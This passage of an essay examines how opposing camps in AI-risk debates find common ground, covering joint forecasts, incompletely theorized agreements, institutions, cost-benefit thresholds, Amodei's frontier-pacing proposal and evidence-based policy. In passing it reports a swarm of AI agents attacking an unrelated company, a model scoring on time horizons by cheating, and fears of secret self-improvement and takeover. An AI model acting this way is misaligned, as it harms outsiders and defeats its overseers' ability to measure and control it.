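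The joint essay left this question open. Its authors first defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They then agreed on five forecasts:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. Automating part of a process will leave bottlenecks elsewhere, and industries will adopt AI gradually.
2. If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the effects won't be normal at all.
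3. AI will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028.
4. Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight.
5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

They also agreed on six points that bear on policy:

- Alignment is unsolved, so people should invest in research on it and treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
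- Current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test their systems, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
- Governments need technical experts of their own.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

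Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote the first draft after talking to both sides, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. He, Kapoor and Larsen had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none, much as Yudkowsky and Christiano had struggled to find something to bet on.

They reached agreement largely by choosing claims they could all accept. Most of the forecasts cover only a few years, and the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, so even they thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. The forecast about strong AGI's effects is an if-then statement of the kind double crux aims for. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI so soon, but they grant that its arrival would mean their view had failed. Some of the wording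 is also weak, such as "possible", which people can accept whether they give an outcome a 20% or a 90% chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two views was hard to find. The joint essay didn't offer one, and it didn't require anyone to change their mind about what happens after 2030.

Some of the shared forecasts can already be checked against evidence. The one about benchmarks looks accurate. The forecasters thought even ARC-AGI-3 might be beaten by 2028, and GPT-6 Astra got almost full marks on it in September 2026 with one of the two harnesses.

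Their prediction about science has done worse. They said that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. If the proof is correct, the prediction failed within a year, at least for mathematics. The prediction's authors could reply that mathematics isn't science, or that an AI isn't working independently when people choose the problem.

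Both sides expected automation to speed up AI research only moderately, but people also dispute whether it is doing so. Smith reports that METR, relying partly on data the public can't see, guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. The technologist Ramez Naam sees no sign of acceleration yet in the industry as a whole.

So opponents can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. But none of the policies depended on AI being bad at mathematics in 2026. Someone who wanted independent audits because AI might improve slowly and unpredictably has at least as much reason to want them if it improves quickly.

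### Accepting a measure for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often support a particular decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. Three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one because she thinks humans have duties to nature, another because ecosystems need the species, and a third because an obscure plant might contain a useful drug.

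In the joint essay, both sides want more alignment research. They could therefore fund the same laboratory, even though they disagree about how important the research will be. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as one safeguard among several. The *AI 2027* team expects the other safeguards to fail against superhuman systems, and so thinks alignment research will become essential.

Sunstein also described the opposite case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone supports equality, including both sides in Fogelin's example of affirmative action quotas. Sunstein called such agreements incompletely specified. They can help people write a constitution together, but they postpone the hard decisions. "AI should be safe" is an agreement of this kind, because it doesn't specify a particular measure, such as requiring auditors to test a model before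 its release.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a split among people who work on AI policy. Some focus on existing problems such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, and others on the long-term effects of much more advanced AI. Stix and Maas suggest that the differences may be overstated, and that even if they are real, the two groups could cooperate on selected policies and have more influence together than apart. For example, a law giving auditors access to companies' models would help both someone checking a hiring tool for discrimination and someone testing a model for deception.

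The allies' different reasons for supporting the law will matter again when someone has to apply it. If the auditors can run only one of the two tests, the allies will disagree about which to choose, and the law doesn't specify one.

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer ask for somewhat more agreement than Sunstein does. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), they recommend meta-consensus, in which people agree on which positions, values and beliefs are reasonable without having to agree on which are right. People can accept that an opponent's values are legitimate, accept that the opponent's factual beliefs are credible, or agree on which options to choose from. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the *AI 2027* team's beliefs as credible, since they write that "our whole thesis might be wrong".

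Whether a vote settles anything can depend on whether the voters agree about the options. Suppose three legislators are choosing whether to pause AI development, slow it or leave it alone.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Pause | Slow | Leave alone |
| Tom | Slow | Leave alone | Pause |
| Grace | Leave alone | Pause | Slow |

By two votes to one, they prefer a pause to a slowdown, a slowdown to leaving AI alone, and leaving AI alone to a pause. Whichever option they choose, a majority prefers another. This happens because Grace ranks a slowdown last, since she thinks it combines the drawbacks of both extremes. If she agreed with the others that a slowdown lies between the extremes, and so ranked it second, it would beat both alternatives, even though all three people's first choices would stay the same.

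Discussion seems to help people see their options the same way. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List and colleagues studied deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens receive balanced information and discuss an issue in moderated groups. Afterwards, more participants ranked the options in ways that fit a common scale. The effect was larger on less prominent issues, so it may be weaker for AI now than it would have been a few years ago, when AI was less prominent.

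### Institutions instead of convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think alignment researchers expect too much from argument. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they attribute to many of these researchers, particularly those around LessWrong, an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same beliefs, values or plans. Leibo and colleagues prefer to treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together anyway.

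One proposed answer is that people rely on conventions, norms and institutions. Drivers with different destinations obey the same traffic laws. Legislators who disagree about nearly everything can still pass a budget because they follow the same procedures. People don't have to like the rules to follow them. Someone who loses a lawsuit may pay damages because she thinks the court is legitimate, because the police will make her, because the system usually benefits her, or out of habit.

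Leibo and colleagues argue that communities have their own norms about what counts as evidence, so nobody should assume that factual disputes will end in agreement either. They accept that better information resolves some disagreements. Institutions can help people cope with the rest. A court, for example, has a procedure for deciding what happened, and both parties have to act on its finding even if one of them still thinks it is false.

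Based on this argument, they recommend spreading decisions about AI among users, developers, platforms and regulators, and letting communities adapt AI systems to their own norms. They also identify two obstacles to cooperation against existential risk. A joint effort may never start, because each party waits for the others or objects to the first proposal. If it does start, some parties may benefit from the extra safety without contributing. Agreement about the danger would not remove either obstacle.

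The weakness of the approach is that people developed courts and legislatures by trial and error over centuries, and Yudkowsky argues that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't leave anyone to learn from the error. Leibo and colleagues want institutions to stop any person, company or AI system from becoming powerful enough to dominate the rest. Their theory is meant to work without agreement on the facts, but whether institutions could react in time depends on a disputed forecast, how suddenly AI will improve, which is the point of disagreement in the joint essay.

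Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, take a similar approach to national strategy. They work with RAND, an American research organisation, and want to turn polarised debates into work on concrete plans. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of their work under the same title, describes one side of the global debate as insisting on rapid progress and the other as seeing AI as an existential threat. Predd and colleagues start from what both sides would need if humanity is to benefit from AI. They propose two prerequisites:

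- an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own lives
- a global security architecture that keeps relations between rivals stable enough for people to build that ecosystem

Predd and colleagues ask opponents to share an aim that a person can accept whether she expects AGI in three years or thirty. Rival governments might accept it too. Yuan reports Predd and colleagues' view that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a future in which they can no longer decide their own course.

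In Sunstein's terms, though, this is an incompletely specified agreement. Andreessen could say that faster progress gives people more control over their lives, and a supporter of *A Narrow Path* could say that only an international treaty would preserve that control. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* likewise calls for common ground that goes beyond disputes over definitions. That may be a good way to start negotiations, but a treaty that limits AGI will have to define it.

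### When the measure costs more

At a January 2026 meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), two members of Congress and a group of security experts looked for "no-regrets" actions, which a government would be glad to have taken whichever forecast proves right. A simple calculation shows why people with different forecasts can agree on cheap measures more easily than on expensive ones. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a probability of p and considers it equivalent to a loss of L. A measure would remove a share r of the risk and cost C. It is worth taking if

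p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L)

In an invented example, the catastrophe would be as bad as losing 100 years of the world's economic output, and a programme of audits and a slowdown would each remove a tenth of the risk. The audits cost 0.1% of one year's output, so they are worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above 0.01%. The slowdown costs 10% of a year's output, so it is worthwhile only for those who put the risk above 1%. In the 2023 project, the final median was 0.12% among the sceptical forecasters and 20% among the concerned ones. Both groups would therefore support the audits in this example, but only the concerned group would support the slowdown.

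The result depends on more than facts about AI. If the sceptics thought the catastrophe ten times as bad, the slowdown would be worthwhile if the risk were above 0.1%, and their estimate would be just high enough for them to support it. If they thought a slowdown wouldn't reduce the risk at all, no estimate of the danger would persuade them.

In September 2026, the AI industry had a version of this argument in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

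Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He didn't propose halting development.

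People who wanted very different things found something to like in this. Rao (2026) defended pacing in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, arguing that "smooth AI is fast AI". On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described how public anger about data centres had merged with fears of misaligned AI. The socialist senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson had suddenly turned their attention to the same danger. The table draws on The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* to show how far some other reactions went.

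| Person | Reaction to slowing down | Specific commitment or demand |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agrees | Will also give evaluators employee-like access |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Supports slowing enough to get alignment right | Supports embedded evaluators, but doesn't want a few companies to control oversight |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposes an industry-wide slowdown | None, because he thinks companies already have strong reasons to be careful |
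| Donald Trump | Opposes it, and calls fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" | None |
| David Krueger, University of Montreal | Thinks it doesn't go far enough | An immediate, indefinite and international moratorium |

Embedded evaluators, a specific and fairly cheap measure, were the one proposal that attracted firm commitments. "Pacing" attracted more general approval, partly because it hadn't yet required anyone to give anything up. On the podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

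The evaluators also have critics who share Amodei's worries. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied in his newsletter (2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. So two people can support evaluators and still disagree about what should happen when the evaluators find something wrong.

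Limits on progress raise a harder problem, because compliance is difficult to verify. As The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out, the 1963 nuclear test treaty covered only explosions that other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground ones. The arms agreements that Amodei takes as a model capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Countries can sign a treaty without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but they need a way to agree on whether each of them is complying.

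The same article describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of two countries racing to build AI. In one version, both countries agree about the danger and would prefer to pause, but neither can do so without some assurance that the other won't carry on. The researchers also found that the more the winner stands to gain, the less room there is for any agreement. Trump had described the largest possible gain when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

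China's leaders didn't welcome the proposal either. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking China to cooperate on safety. A Chinese official could therefore share Amodei's fear of misaligned agents and still see the plan as an attempt to hold China back.

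Later events fit the calculation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The "speed limits" he wanted, which would stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, were still an outline for a law.

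### How much evidence should come first?

Many of these reactions reflect a disagreement about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding, not hype, should inform AI policy. A rule aimed at the wrong danger can waste money, block useful products and leave the real danger untouched.

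Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but think a high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are familiar and simple to measure are easier to document than new or diffuse ones. Companies also control much of the relevant information and can choose what to disclose. Casper and colleagues compare the situation to the debates about tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries tried to delay regulation by calling for more research.

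The best reply from advocates of evidence is that they aren't asking anyone to wait. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to produce evidence as well as follow it. They recommend encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about safety, monitoring harms after release, and protecting independent researchers from legal threats. An advocate could add that tobacco companies lost the argument because scientists eventually had overwhelming evidence. If suspicion had been enough to win, the companies could have cast suspicion on their critics just as easily.

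Casper and colleagues' best reply is that governments shouldn't demand the same proof for every kind of rule. A duty to report accidents needs much less justification than a ban on a product, because it imposes little burden and produces the evidence everyone says they want. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and having independent experts assess risks.

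The two lists overlap a great deal, even though Krueger wants to stop frontier development and many advocates of evidence-based policy don't. The two sides still disagree about what to do while the evidence comes in. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak then to teach researchers much about alignment. Krueger could answer that by the time the evidence arrived, companies had built systems that attacked outsiders.

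People can narrow this gap by deciding on the response before the evidence arrives. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and others proposed that experts work out which policies would suit which conditions, such as a model having a particular dangerous capability. Experts can agree on what to do in a given case even if they disagree about how likely it is. A legislature could then write the response into law, and a sceptic might vote for it because he expects the condition never to be met. If tests later showed that it had been met, he would have a reason to dispute the finding, so the law would also have to specify who runs the tests and how they count the results. For instance, a rule for models with time horizons above 100 hours would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol only if the law counted cheating as success.
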